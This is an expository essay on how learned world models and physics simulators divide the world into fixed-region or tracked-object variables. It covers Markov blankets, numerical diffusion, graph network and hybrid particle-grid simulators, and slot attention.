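# Fixed regions or tracked objects: causal boundaries in learned world models

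## Two ways to divide a changing world into variables

A world model is the part of a system that represents the state of its surroundings and predicts how that state will change. The idea goes back to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. It reached neural networks in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by World Labs, a company that builds models of three-dimensional scenes. The term is now used more loosely. In *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), Chu, Zhang and colleagues found that computer-vision researchers often mean a generator of video or 3D scenes, whereas reinforcement-learning researchers mean a learned rule for how one state leads to the next. In their own core definition, which is close to the second usage, a world model predicts the next state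 from the current state and an action. This prediction is written $p_\theta(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_t)$, where $z_t$ is the model's internal state at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. An agent with such a model can compare the likely results of several actions before acting.

World Labs describes the state of the world as a complete account of a given moment, with every object, position, velocity and property. An agent never has that account, only observations such as the pixels of a video frame. This definition also presupposes objects, but a video frame contains only a grid of colour values. A model's internal state has to consist of variables, which are quantities that can take different values, and a person or a training process has to settle what each variable describes.

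One option is to attach each variable to a fixed region, such as a grid cell or an image patch, so that it describes whatever is there at the time. The other is to attach each variable to a tracked entity, such as a particle or a ball, so that it describes the entity's current position and state wherever it goes. Physicists call a description at fixed points Eulerian and one that follows each bit of matter Lagrangian. *Simulation Methods for Multiphysics Phenomena in Visual Computing* (2026) defines the terms in much the same way.

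Machine learning uses both. Most large vision models divide each image into a fixed grid of patches, regardless of what they show. Daniel, Qi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Latent Particle World Models* that this approach still dominates large-scale, general-purpose work, and they contrast it with how text is divided. A sentence about a blue ball moving towards a green square splits into words, several of which name a thing or a property, whereas a picture of the same event splits into patches that may each contain part of the ball and part of the background.

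The video game Pong gives a small example of tracked entities. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes an algorithm that detects the objects on the screen, searches the game's memory for the numbers that determine their properties, and then looks for equations that update those numbers. The resulting model has variables for the player, the enemy, the ball and the scores. Memory location 58, for instance, holds the ball's horizontal speed. Although this location is fixed in the computer's memory, its variable counts as a tracked-entity variable because it describes the ball wherever it is on the screen.

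### A block on a ring of eight cells

A toy world shows the difference exactly. It has eight cells in a ring, numbered 0 to 7, and one block that moves one cell to the right at each step, going from cell 7 back to cell 0.

Described by region, this world has eight binary variables. The variable $x_i(t)$ is 1 if cell $i$ holds a block at time $t$ and 0 if it does not. The law of motion is

$$x_i(t+1) = x_{i-1}(t),$$

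with the index counted round the ring, so that $x_0(t+1) = x_7(t)$. Each cell takes over the last value of the cell to its left. Described by entity, the same world has a single variable, the block's position $p(t)$, and the law is

$$p(t+1) = p(t) + 1 \bmod 8,$$

where "mod 8" means that 7 + 1 gives 0. If the block starts in cell 2, the two descriptions run as follows.

| Step $t$ | By region: $x_0$ to $x_7$ | By entity: $p$ |
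|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 7 |
| 6 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

In general, eight binary variables can form $2^8 = 256$ patterns, enough for 8 bits of information. But if an observer knows that the ring holds exactly one block, only eight of those patterns are possible. If the eight are equally likely, learning which one holds gives $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. The position $p$ has eight possible values, so it also carries 3 bits. Each description determines the other, since $x_i(t) = 1$ exactly when $p(t) = i$, and $p(t) = \sum_i i\,x_i(t)$. A perfect predictor of either description is therefore a perfect predictor of the other.

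Still, only the entity description has a variable that stays with the block. In the region description, $x_2$ records the block's presence, then $x_3$, then $x_4$, and each cell variable does so for one step in eight. Following the block through the cells therefore requires a rule for switching variables. Because the motion on this ring never varies, the rule needs only the starting position and the time. The value to read at time $t$ is $x_{p(0)+t}(t)$, again counting round the ring.

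The region description also has an advantage when the number of blocks is uncertain. The same eight variables and the same law apply whether the ring is empty, full or partly filled. The entity description needs another variable for each additional block, and some way to handle blocks that appear or disappear.

With two blocks, A and B, the two descriptions are no longer equivalent. There are 28 ways to fill two of the eight cells, but 56 ways to assign A and B to different cells. The extra bit specifies which block is which. If the blocks look alike, an observer can't recover that bit from the cells at a single moment, but one who knew the starting arrangement and has watched ever since can do so by tracing each block from cell to cell. In the region description, a block's identity over time is therefore recorded in the history of many variables rather than in any single one.

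### Causal graphs and Markov blankets

The laws of the ring also settle which variables influence which. A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from direct causes to effects. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, introduce the underlying mathematics, that of Bayesian networks. A variable with an arrow into another is its parent, the other is its child, and the probability of any complete set of values is the product of one factor for each variable given its parents:

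$$p(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \prod_i p(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}(v_i)).$$

The arrows must not form a loop. Because things in the world often influence each other, the usual remedy is to give every variable a separate node at each time step, so that arrows run from earlier to later.

Drawn this way, the region description of the ring is a set of eight separate chains. One of them runs $x_2(0) \to x_3(1) \to x_4(2)$ and so on, and the value stays the same along each chain. The entity description is the single chain $p(0) \to p(1) \to p(2)$. The arrows of the region graph do not show that there is exactly one block. Showing this would require extra arrows at $t = 0$ to link the eight starting values, whereas a single position variable already implies it. In richer worlds, the arrows between entities may appear and disappear as the entities touch and separate.

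A graph of this kind allows a precise definition of a boundary. Let $z$ be a set of variables on the inside of something, $b$ a set on its boundary, and $s$ all the rest. In the notation of Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, $b$ is a Markov blanket of $z$ if

$$z \perp s \mid b, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p(s, z \mid b) = p(s \mid b)\,p(z \mid b).$$

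For someone who already knows the boundary, learning about the outside does not change any estimate of the inside, and vice versa. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea in the 1980s as an aid to calculation.

In a directed graph, the blanket of a node consists of its parents, its children and its co-parents, which are the other parents of its children. Bruineberg and colleagues give an example with 18 hidden variables and two observed ones, in which the node $x_{10}$ has two parents, two children and two co-parents. Anyone who knows the values of those six can ignore the other variables when estimating $x_{10}$. The blanket includes co-parents, even though they neither cause the node nor result from it, because observing a shared effect makes its causes informative about each other. For example, if either of two hands could have pushed a ball, an observer who knows that the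 ball moved and then learns that the left hand was still has more reason to think the right hand pushed it.

On the ring, the blanket of $x_3(t)$ consists of its parent $x_2(t-1)$ and its child $x_4(t+1)$, since it has no co-parents. If we group cell 3's variables across all times and ignore the starting arrangement, their blanket is the two neighbouring cells. The block enters through one and leaves through the other. This blanket is a valid boundary, but it surrounds a fixed place rather than the block that moves through it.

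A causal boundary is the matching idea about influence. It divides a thing from the rest of the world so that all influence between them passes through the variables on the boundary. Beck and Ramstead connect the two ideas through a system in which the inside and the outside each respond to the boundary but never directly to each other. The inside and outside are then independent given the boundary's whole path through time. Beck and Ramstead caution that a blanket marks only a possible way to split a system in two. For example, cell 3 has a blanket but is not an object in any ordinary sense. They also observe that most work has attached blankets to fixed components. If a thing's route depends on events, nobody can list in advance the cells that will form its edge. *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* raises this objection to drawing blankets around agents in a low-level physical model.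 Its author later granted that the argument makes an unnecessary assumption about how blankets relate to causal models.

### The world, the layout and the trained network

Discussions of fixed and tracked variables tend to conflate three questions: what the world is like, how a designer structures a network, and what the network learns to represent. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

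Both descriptions are true of the ring, so the ring itself gives no reason to prefer either. Bruineberg and colleagues make the general point by distinguishing map from territory. Blankets in Pearl's sense are properties of a model, and a modeller may use them without claiming anything about real edges in nature. Some writers on living systems treat blankets as physical boundaries between organism and environment, but Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this requires premises the mathematics does not provide. Their argument does not imply that all divisions are equally good. Beck and Ramstead look for divisions that make the whole system's behaviour simple to describe, and how well a division meets that standard depends on the system.

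The designer chooses the layout, which can fall between the two options. Daniel and colleagues describe their network as lying between fixed patches whose features change and free-moving particles that a model has to track. Each of their particles starts in one patch of the image, is identified by that patch in every frame, and can move only within a limited area around it. Different particles presumably have to represent an object as it crosses the whole image.

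A model laid out with one slot per object may not learn to use its slots that way. *HCLSM* (2026) describes a world model with 32 slots, each a vector meant to describe one object. When its designers switched on every training objective from the start, the network spread a single code across all 32 slots, and no slot represented a particular object. They attribute this to such a code being easier to predict, so that the pressure to predict well worked against the division into objects.

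Conversely, features from a patch-based network can be used to track objects. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) froze a network trained without any signal about motion, then followed objects through three videos by matching patch features from frame to frame. The matches followed a robot's gripper, tracked a cat's head through a full turn of its body, and found a plant again after it had left the view. Three videos are a small sample, and the matching procedure helped by searching near each object's last known position. The features contained enough information to follow an object, but this doesn't show whether any variable in the network was tracking it.

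*Path Integration and Object-Location Binding Emerge in an Action-Conditioned Predictive Sequence Network* (2026) looks more closely at a network's internals. The network predicts which labelled item a jump of the gaze will land on, and it was right 99.2% of the time on jumps that the experimenters had withheld for the first 100 steps. They infer that it stores where each item is, and hypothesize that it does this with a table that pairs positions with labels. As long as the items stay still, such a table can be read equally well as a list of fixed regions with labels or a list of tracked objects with positions, so distinguishing the two formats would require items that move.

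A model can have slots that match objects closely and still not be causal. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) distinguishes a model that divides the state into objects from a causal model, which has to capture how the state would change if someone intervened, for example by moving an object. For a similar reason, *From Observation to Insight* (2026) holds that object slots "are not yet explanatory variables". *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) distinguishes between predicting what comes next, turning observations into usable variables, and specifying the mechanisms that connect them.

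### Goals about a particular thing

The choice of variables matters when a system is meant to pursue a goal about one particular object. Such a goal needs a pointer, meaning whatever connects the goal to the part of the world model that represents that object. Suppose block A starts in cell 2 of the ring, block B starts in cell 5, and the goal is for A to reach cell 0. With region variables, the obvious test is $x_0 = 1$, but block B satisfies it at step 3, while A is still in cell 5. With entity variables, the test is $p_A = 0$, which becomes true when A arrives at step 6. A designer who has only region variables can still express the goal, but has to add a way to track A.

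In a trained network, the designer also has to find the right variable, and the network's layout may be a poor guide to where it is. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) examines MolmoAct2, a network that controls a robot from images and written instructions. The researchers copied internal activity from one run into another to see which parts carried the position of the object the robot was meant to handle. They found the position in the text as well as in the image patches. At the network's 18th layer, copying just four pieces of text kept 89% of the effect of copying all 79 that they searched. The four were the noun that names the object, the full stop at the end of the instruction, and two occurrences of the word "the". A few layers later, the smallest adequate set had grown to ten or eleven pieces, so a designer who looked only at the noun would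 have missed much of what the network was using.

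## Cells, particles and graph networks in physics simulation

The block on the ring moved exactly one cell per step, which is why its two descriptions agreed perfectly. Water and air do not move in whole cells, and since the 1950s people who simulate them on computers have had to choose between fixed cells and moving particles, or combine the two.

### One flow, two descriptions

A thermometer that hangs from a bridge gives an Eulerian record of a river's temperature, and one in a boat that drifts with the water gives a Lagrangian record. What links them is the velocity field $\mathbf u(\mathbf x,t)$, the velocity of whatever fluid is at place $\mathbf x$ at time $t$. Siddharth and Ravi (2026), in *Introductory Notes on Learning²*, obtain the path $\mathbf X(t)$ of a bit of fluid by solving

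$$\frac{d\mathbf X}{dt} = \mathbf u(\mathbf X(t),t).$$

Each point of the fluid moves with the field's velocity at its current position. Solving this equation of motion for every starting point gives the flow map. The flow map plays the same role for a fluid as the switching rule did for the block on the ring, but it depends on the velocity along the whole path.

Now let $\varphi$ be any quantity that varies over the fluid, such as temperature. The boat's thermometer reads $\varphi(\mathbf X(t),t)$, which can change because time passes and because the boat moves. The chain rule of calculus separates the two causes:

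$$\frac{D\varphi}{Dt} = \frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial t} + \mathbf u\cdot\nabla\varphi.$$

The left side is the material derivative, the rate of change measured from the boat. The term $\partial\varphi/\partial t$ is the rate measured from the bridge, and $\mathbf u\cdot\nabla\varphi$ is the speed of the flow times the slope of $\varphi$ along it. Suppose the temperature under every bridge stays constant over time, but the river is 0.5 °C warmer with each kilometre downstream. A thermometer on a boat drifting at 2 km/h then rises by 1 °C per hour.

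The opposite case matters more for world models. If a patch of dye keeps its concentration $\varphi$ as it drifts with velocity $\mathbf u$, then $D\varphi/Dt = 0$, so $\partial\varphi/\partial t = -\mathbf u\cdot\nabla\varphi$. The variables at fixed locations must therefore change as the patch passes, even though the dye's own concentration stays constant.

### How each description goes wrong on a computer

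The equation holds for a smooth flow with a value at every point. A computer can store only finitely many values, and storing them in cells causes different errors than storing them on particles.

Suppose that a block fills one cell and moves to the right by half a cell per step. A simple and common rule for fixed cells, the upwind scheme, updates each cell from its own value and that of the cell upstream:

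$$\varphi_i' = \varphi_i - c\,(\varphi_i - \varphi_{i-1}),$$

where $c$ is the fraction of a cell that the flow crosses in one step. With $c = 0.5$ this becomes $\varphi_i' = 0.5\,\varphi_i + 0.5\,\varphi_{i-1}$, so half of each cell's contents moves on and half stays behind.

| Step | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Particle's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
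| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 | 2 |

The cell values still add up to 1, and their weighted average position is cell 2, which is correct. But the block now covers five cells, and no cell holds more than 6/16 of it. A particle that carries the block adds 0.5 to its position at each step, so after four steps it has moved two cells and the block is still whole.

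The fractions are the chances of getting 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 heads in four tosses of a fair coin. The spread grows in the same way, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$ cells after $n$ steps, or one cell after four steps and five after a hundred. This effect, called numerical diffusion, looks like ink spreading in still water. For a flow of speed $u$ and cells of width $\Delta x$, the scheme behaves approximately as if the material had a diffusivity of $u\,\Delta x\,(1-c)/2$, even if the real material has none. At $c=1$ the error vanishes, and the rule becomes the law of the ring. Smaller cells also reduce the error, but halving their width in three dimensions takes eight times as many cells and, at the same $c$, twice as many steps. More elaborate schemes smear less, though some of them produce false ripples beside sharp edges.

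A particle keeps its contents intact but can end up in the wrong place. For example, a computer might move a particle around a whirlpool in straight steps, each along the particle's current velocity. If each step covers a tenth of the radius, the particle moves about 0.5% further out per step, and after one full turn it is 37% too far from the centre. Siddharth and Ravi use a more accurate method, fourth-order Runge-Kutta, which evaluates the velocity four times per step. In the whirlpool, it would reduce this error in distance to less than a millionth of the radius after one turn. The method can't correct errors in the velocity field itself. Particles also tend to crowd together in some areas and leave others nearly empty.

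### What it costs to follow the material

A grid cell always has the same neighbours, but a particle's neighbours change, so the simulator has to keep searching for them. Comparing every particle with every other takes time proportional to $N^2$ for $N$ particles. Rochman-Sharabi, Lewin and Louppe (2024), in *A Neural Material Point Method for Particle-based Emulation*, note that search trees reduce this to $N \log N$, and sorting the particles into boxes reduces it to $N$. Particle methods also often need 30 to 50 nearby particles for a stable estimate of how steeply a quantity changes, whereas a grid can use as few as two adjacent values, according to Li, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Hybrid Lagrangian-Eulerian Model for Lagrangian Fluid Simulation*.

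Engineers can avoid searching for each point's neighbours by joining material points into a mesh, which makes those neighbours permanent. This works well for a bending beam but badly for a swirling fluid. If a current runs faster higher up, the top edge of a square cell of fluid might gain one cell width on the bottom edge every second. After ten seconds, the cell would be a sliver about ten times as long as it is tall. In more complicated flows, the mesh tangles as corners cross over one another, and the simulation fails unless someone builds a new mesh and copies the values across. That copying averages nearby values, which brings back some of the smearing that the moving mesh avoided.

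Splitting and merging are also difficult for a mesh that follows the water. When a drop breaks in two, the mesh has to split with it, and when two drops meet, their meshes have to be joined. Loose particles avoid this because their neighbours depend only on distance. Li and colleagues therefore regard a bursting dam and a stretching droplet as natural cases for particles. For the dam, a fixed grid would need small cells everywhere a splash might reach, and most of them would be empty most of the time.

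### Grids behind particles and meshes that move on their own

Particle-in-cell methods, which date from the 1950s, represent material as particles but solve the equations of motion on a grid. Their descendant, the material point method, is now a standard tool for simulating snow, soil and other materials that flow and break, and Disney used it for the snow in *Frozen*. As Rochman-Sharabi and colleagues describe it, the simulator starts each time step by spreading the particles' mass and momentum onto nearby grid points. It solves the equations there, where each point's neighbours are fixed and gradients are easy to compute. It then interpolates the result back to the particles, moves them, and resets the grid, which keeps the grid from tangling.

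The transfers between particles and grid smooth out some differences in velocity. If two particles moving at 1 and 3 metres per second contribute equally to one grid point, the point gets a velocity of 2 metres per second, and if both particles then adopt that velocity, they lose their relative motion. A 1986 variant called FLIP reduces this loss by adding only the change in the grid's velocity to each particle's existing velocity. With either method, a particle of sand remains sand, and its position does not blur across several cells.

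Arbitrary Lagrangian-Eulerian methods keep a mesh but let it move with a velocity $\mathbf w$ of the engineer's choosing. The material derivative becomes

$$\frac{D\varphi}{Dt} = \left.\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial t}\right|_{\text{mesh}} + (\mathbf u-\mathbf w)\cdot\nabla\varphi,$$

where the first term on the right is the rate of change at a moving mesh point. Setting $\mathbf w=0$ gives fixed cells, and setting $\mathbf w=\mathbf u$ gives a mesh that follows the material. If the mesh in the table above moved by half a cell per step, the block would never leave its cell and nothing would smear. An engineer might let the mesh follow a flapping wing near its surface and hold it still further away.

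A variable on such a mesh belongs to a point that can move but doesn't follow the material, so tracking the material takes extra work. Siddharth and Ravi tracked air flowing past a wing section in a simulation with 44,100 mesh points and 150 snapshots. They traced 1,184 particles through the velocity field and, because the mesh points can move, matched each particle to its nearest mesh point again in every snapshot. Computing the paths took about 3.4 hours on one processor core. They suggest using such paths to constrain learned models, since paths can be computed from any predicted velocity field and checked.

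### A graph network simulator, step by step

A graph network simulator learns its update rule from examples, whereas all the methods so far rely on equations that a physicist wrote down. Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues introduced the best-known design in *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (2020) and trained it on simulations of water, sand and a sticky material they call goop. Newer models have beaten it on many tests, but most still use it as a reference point.

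The simulator represents the material as particles, each of which is a node in a graph. A node's input consists of the particle's last five velocities, its material type and its distance from any nearby wall. The best version leaves out absolute position, so that the network has to apply the same physics everywhere. An edge joins every pair of particles closer than a set radius, which in the two-dimensional tests was usually 0.015 in a container about 1 unit wide. This gives each particle roughly 10 to 20 neighbours. Each edge's input is the displacement and distance between its two particles. Small neural networks turn each node's and each edge's input into a vector of 128 numbers.

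Next comes message passing. If $\mathbf v_i$ is the vector of particle $i$ and $\mathbf e_{ij}$ that of the edge between $i$ and $j$, one round computes

$$\mathbf m_{ij} = f_e(\mathbf e_{ij},\mathbf v_i,\mathbf v_j), \qquad \mathbf v_i \leftarrow \mathbf v_i + f_v\Big(\mathbf v_i,\textstyle\sum_j \mathbf m_{ij}\Big), \qquad \mathbf e_{ij} \leftarrow \mathbf e_{ij} + \mathbf m_{ij},$$

where $f_e$ and $f_v$ are learned networks that all edges and all nodes share. Each node thus adds up messages from its neighbours and revises its own vector. Ten rounds follow one another, each with its own learned networks, and a final network converts every node's vector into an acceleration $\mathbf a_i$. Ordinary arithmetic does the rest. With time measured in steps, the new velocity is the old velocity plus $\mathbf a_i$, and the new position is the old position plus the new velocity. The simulator then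 discards the edges, searches for neighbours again and starts the next step.

The edges are in part the arrows of a causal graph that changes as particles move. But each time step includes ten rounds of message passing, so a particle's acceleration can depend on others up to ten edges away, a distance of up to 0.15. An edge marks a channel in the computation, which may not correspond to a direct physical influence. The model also draws edges based only on distance, whereas other models learn which things interact.

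Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained the network on single steps, with the true acceleration as the target. In a long simulation, each step starts from the network's own slightly wrong predictions, so they added small random errors to the velocities during training. The amount of noise and the number of message-passing rounds strongly affected long simulations. A model trained on scenes with at most about 2,500 water particles produced plausible motion for 85,000 particles in a space 32 times as large, for 5,000 steps.

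For water in three dimensions, the network was slower than the conventional simulator, taking 0.358 seconds per step on a graphics processor against 0.104 seconds on an ordinary six-core processor. Most of the network's time went on finding each particle's neighbours. With the neighbours computed in advance, a step took 0.071 seconds.

Measuring the error of a particle simulator raises the same problem as telling two identical blocks apart. If the network swaps the positions of particles A and B, the average squared error per particle may be large even though the water fills exactly the right places. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues therefore also measured optimal transport, the least total movement that would turn the predicted cloud of particles into the true one, regardless of which particle is which. They suggest that such measures may be more appropriate when the aim is to predict which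 regions the material will occupy.

### Bodies, meshes and faces

The nodes of a graph network can represent things other than particles. *Graph networks as learnable physics engines for inference and control* (2018) uses one node for each rigid part of a body and one edge for each joint. This gives very few variables, each tracking a recognisable part, but somebody has to specify the parts and joints in advance. Nodes can also be fixed points in space rather than tracked objects, as in some learned models of airflow.

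A surface mesh helps with solid objects because its edges persist, so the network does not have to recompute at each step which points belong together. Contact is harder to handle. MeshGraphNets, a mesh-based successor to the particle design, detects contact between the corner points of different meshes, and a large flat face has points only at its corners. If the corner of one box lands in the middle of another box's square face, 1 metre wide, the nearest mesh point on that face is about 71 centimetres away. A search radius large enough to catch this collision would also connect many points that are far from touching.

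*Learning rigid dynamics with face interaction graph networks* (2022) deals with this by letting faces exchange messages directly. When two faces of different objects come within a set distance, the network, called FIGNet, adds an edge from the three corners of one triangle to the three corners of the other. It also gives each object a node connected to all of that object's mesh points. A push on one side of a box can then affect the far side in two rounds of messages instead of crossing the mesh point by point. The object node is a tracked-entity variable for the whole box, although FIGNet gets the division into objects from the meshes rather than having to learn it.

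### Learned simulators on fixed grids

The largest general-purpose simulators use fixed regions instead. *Walrus* (McCabe, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) presents a transformer, a network that repeatedly updates each of its vectors, called tokens, with information from the others. The model was trained on a wide range of fluid-like systems and outperformed earlier models of its kind on both short and long predictions. It has 1.3 billion parameters and uses a fixed 32 tokens along each axis for two-dimensional data (*Sparse probes and murky physics*, 2026), so 1,024 tokens cover the whole scene. One simulation in a closely related training set has a grid of 128 by 384 points (*Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence*, 2026). At 32 tokens per axis, each token would cover a block of 4 by 12 points.

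In two dimensions the model takes six successive frames and predicts the change to the next one. It therefore has to predict a change wherever something passes by, as the equation for drifting dye requires. A network with several frames and a wide view can learn a much better rule than averaging two cells, so it doesn't have to smear the dye as the upwind scheme does. Even so, no token stays with a particular bit of fluid.

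*Universal Physics Transformers* (Alkin, Fürst and colleagues, 2024) avoids both grids and particles inside the network. Its encoder samples the input points (up to 2,048 in the pipe-flow tests), gathers information from around each one, and compresses the result into 512 vectors. A transformer moves these vectors forward in time, and a decoder gives the velocity at any position the user chooses. The designers do not assign the vectors to places or to pieces of material.

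This saves a lot of computing time. In a test on the air pressure around cars, a small version reached an error of 2.31 with 4 seconds of training per pass through the data. A rival that converts its input to a fine regular grid reached a lower error of 2.14 but needed 900 seconds per pass. For the pipe flows, the conventional solver took 120 seconds on 16 processors and the network took 0.3 seconds on a graphics processor, which Alkin and colleagues report as a 400-fold speed-up. On the same 16 processors, the network took 3 seconds, so the method itself is about 40 times faster.

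They also trained the network on particle data, and it predicted velocities more accurately than two particle-based graph networks as the simulation went on. But it predicts the velocity field and no longer has the particles' positions after the first step. To find where a particle had gone, a user would have to trace it through the predicted field with the flow-map equation. *Adaptive Physics Transformer with Fused Global-Local Attention for Subsurface Energy Systems* (2026) applies a similar encoder and decoder to underground carbon dioxide storage, with 256 sampled points and only 1.38 million parameters. Some of the models it was compared with accept only regular grids, so its designers first had to interpolate the irregular simulation data onto such grids.

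### Learned hybrids

Errors can compound in particle networks, a problem that a grid might fix. Li and colleagues describe how a particle drifts slightly, so the next search connects it to the wrong neighbours, which push it further off course. Messages also travel only a short distance per round. *CORGI* (2025) points out that such networks do a poor job of keeping fluids incompressible, and adds a grid component to capture global features of the flow.

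Rochman-Sharabi and colleagues' NeuralMPM follows the material point method but replaces its equations with a neural network. It averages the particles' velocities over the cells of a grid, usually 64 by 64, and records how many particles each cell holds. An image-processing network then predicts the grid velocities for the next eight steps at once, and these are used to move the particles. The method does not search for each particle's neighbours. The table compares NeuralMPM with the 2020 graph network simulator, which the same researchers retrained. Errors are in thousandths, and lower is better.

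| Test | Error per particle: NeuralMPM | Error per particle: graph network | Error in overall distribution: NeuralMPM | Error in overall distribution: graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water on ramps | 13.92 | 11.75 | 68 | 90 |
| Sand on ramps | 3.12 | 3.11 | 61 | 84 |
| Goop | 2.18 | 2.4 | 55 | 73 |
| Mixed materials | 9.6 | 14.79 | 66 | 105 |
| Breaking dam | 29.07 | 87.04 | 348 | 384 |
| Variable gravity | 14.48 | 134 | 92 | 350 |

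For water on ramps, the graph network placed individual particles more accurately, while NeuralMPM was better at predicting where there would be water. A hybrid can thus improve predictions of which regions are full without improving the tracking of individual particles. The goop result depends on whose numbers one trusts, because Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues reported an error of 1.89 for their own model that Rochman-Sharabi and colleagues could not reproduce.

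NeuralMPM trained in about 15 hours, compared with 240 for the graph network, and ran five to ten times as fast. It could also process tens of millions of particles on one graphics processor, while the graph network had difficulty reaching half a million, although these tests used untrained networks and measured only speed and memory. NeuralMPM's weakness is its sensitivity to cell size. Large cells lose detail, and small cells contain so few particles that a pool of liquid breaks up into isolated dots.

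In *Particle-Grid Neural Dynamics for Learning Deformable Object Models from RGB-D Videos*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to real objects. They used depth cameras to film robot arms handling rope, cloth, soft toys, boxes, paper bags and bread, and tracked points on each object with existing vision software. Their network processes all the particles together, predicts velocities on a grid with points one or two centimetres apart, and interpolates those velocities back to the particles.

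Another version tested had no grid and predicted the velocities directly at the particles. The rest of the network stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the grid. Over three seconds, the grid lowered the average error for every type of object, from 12% for boxes to 47% for bread. The results varied a lot from clip to clip, so the smaller differences are less reliable. A graph network did worse than the full model on all six types. However, the full model can't add or remove particles during a prediction, so no variable represents material that comes into view later.

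Li and colleagues add a set of fixed points to a graph network of particles. The network thins out the particles, since many in a calm region move almost identically, and combines the rest onto the fixed points with learned weights. At each step it also compares the particles with velocities averaged at the fixed points, which it uses as a reference. On four two-dimensional flows it had a lower error than all seven models it was compared with, including the 2020 graph network and NeuralMPM, and they report that its speed remains competitive. They tried several grid sizes on one flow and found that 32 points per side worked best, while 8 and 64 both did badly.

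The anchor seems to delay the drift without stopping it, since it helped less over longer simulations. Li and colleagues compared their model with GraphUnet, a particle network with no fixed points, on simulated water falling into a box. After 25 steps, their model's error in the overall distribution was about one-ninth of GraphUnet's. After 200 steps it was only 6% smaller, although their model's error in the water's energy was still far lower.

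Their tests also suggest that adding a grid doesn't always help. NeuralMPM had about 65 times the error of the plain graph network on water circulating in a closed box and nearly four times on a decaying whirlpool, but it had the lower error on the breaking dam. Li and colleagues gave it a coarser grid than its inventors had and left out the usual training aids, which may explain part of the gap. The better layout therefore depends on the flow and the details of training. Of the experiments here, only Zhang and colleagues' test without the grid isolates the difference between fixed and moving variables.

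### Particles and objects

Particles are tracked entities, but they are rarely the entities that people care about. Their number is often a choice of resolution. Li and colleagues simulated the same kind of whirlpool with 3,600 particles and with 40,000, and the extra particles did not represent extra objects in the water. No single particle represents the whirlpool, which in a river can stay in place while the water that forms it is constantly replaced.

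A solid block is a more favourable case, since its particles stay together. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues marked a floating block's particles as rigid but gave the network no other help. The block kept its shape as it bobbed in a bath, but slowly began to deform when they shook the container for 1,500 steps. They suspect that the network has trouble tracking the original shape because its input covers only the last few steps. The model had a variable for each particle but none for the block as a whole.

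A designer can still find the block by listing its particles at the start. The same list works at every later step as long as the simulator never renumbers the particles, which is a real advantage over fixed cells. Separate lists also distinguish two blocks floating in the bath, which share the label "rigid". The lists don't settle how to treat an object that breaks. When Zhang and colleagues' robots tore pieces of bread in two, every particle kept its variable, but this doesn't determine whether the original piece still exists or which half it became.

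## How object slots are learned and kept on the same object

The person who sets up a particle simulator specifies its particles, but a model given only video receives a grid of colours and has to discover the entities itself, usually without labels. Object-centric learning is the field that works on this problem, most commonly by training a network with slots, one vector per object. In video, each slot must also stay on the same object from frame to frame, which slot learning for single images does not ensure.

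### Slot attention

Most current methods build on slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced for still images in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). An image network first turns the picture into $N$ feature vectors, one for each location, so the process starts from fixed-region variables. The $K$ slots start as random draws from a single distribution, whose mean and spread the network learns. Learned matrices then give each feature a key $\mathbf k_i$ and a value $\mathbf v_i$, and each slot a query $\mathbf q_j$, all of length $D$. The score $M_{ij} = \mathbf k_i\cdot\mathbf q_j/\sqrt D$ is high when feature $i$ fits slot $j$. A softmax turns the scores into weights:

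$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{il}}}.$$

The sum runs over the slots, so each feature's weights add up to 1, and one slot can gain a larger share of a feature only if other slots lose some of theirs. Researchers call this competition between slots. In ordinary attention, the sum would run over the features, and every slot could attend to the same conspicuous object while ignoring the rest of the image.

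Suppose there are two slots, and one feature has scores of 2 and 0 with them. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, slot 1 gets $7.39/8.39 \approx 0.88$ of the feature and slot 2 gets 0.12. Let a second feature have scores of 0 and 1, which give weights of 0.27 and 0.73. Each slot then takes a weighted mean of the features' values:

$$\mathbf u_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{ij}\,\mathbf v_i, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} a_{lj}}.$$

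Dividing slot 1's weights, 0.88 and 0.27, by their total gives 0.77 and 0.23, so the slot's mean mostly reflects the first feature. For slot 2, the weights become 0.14 and 0.86.

Finally, a gated recurrent unit, a small network that learns how much of an old vector to keep, combines $\mathbf u_j$ with the slot's previous contents. All slots share the same unit. The revised slots produce new queries and the process repeats, three times in the original experiments. Slot 1 now resembles the first feature more closely, so it will usually get an even larger share of that feature in the next round. This resembles k-means clustering, which assigns points to the nearest centre and then moves each centre to the mean of its points.

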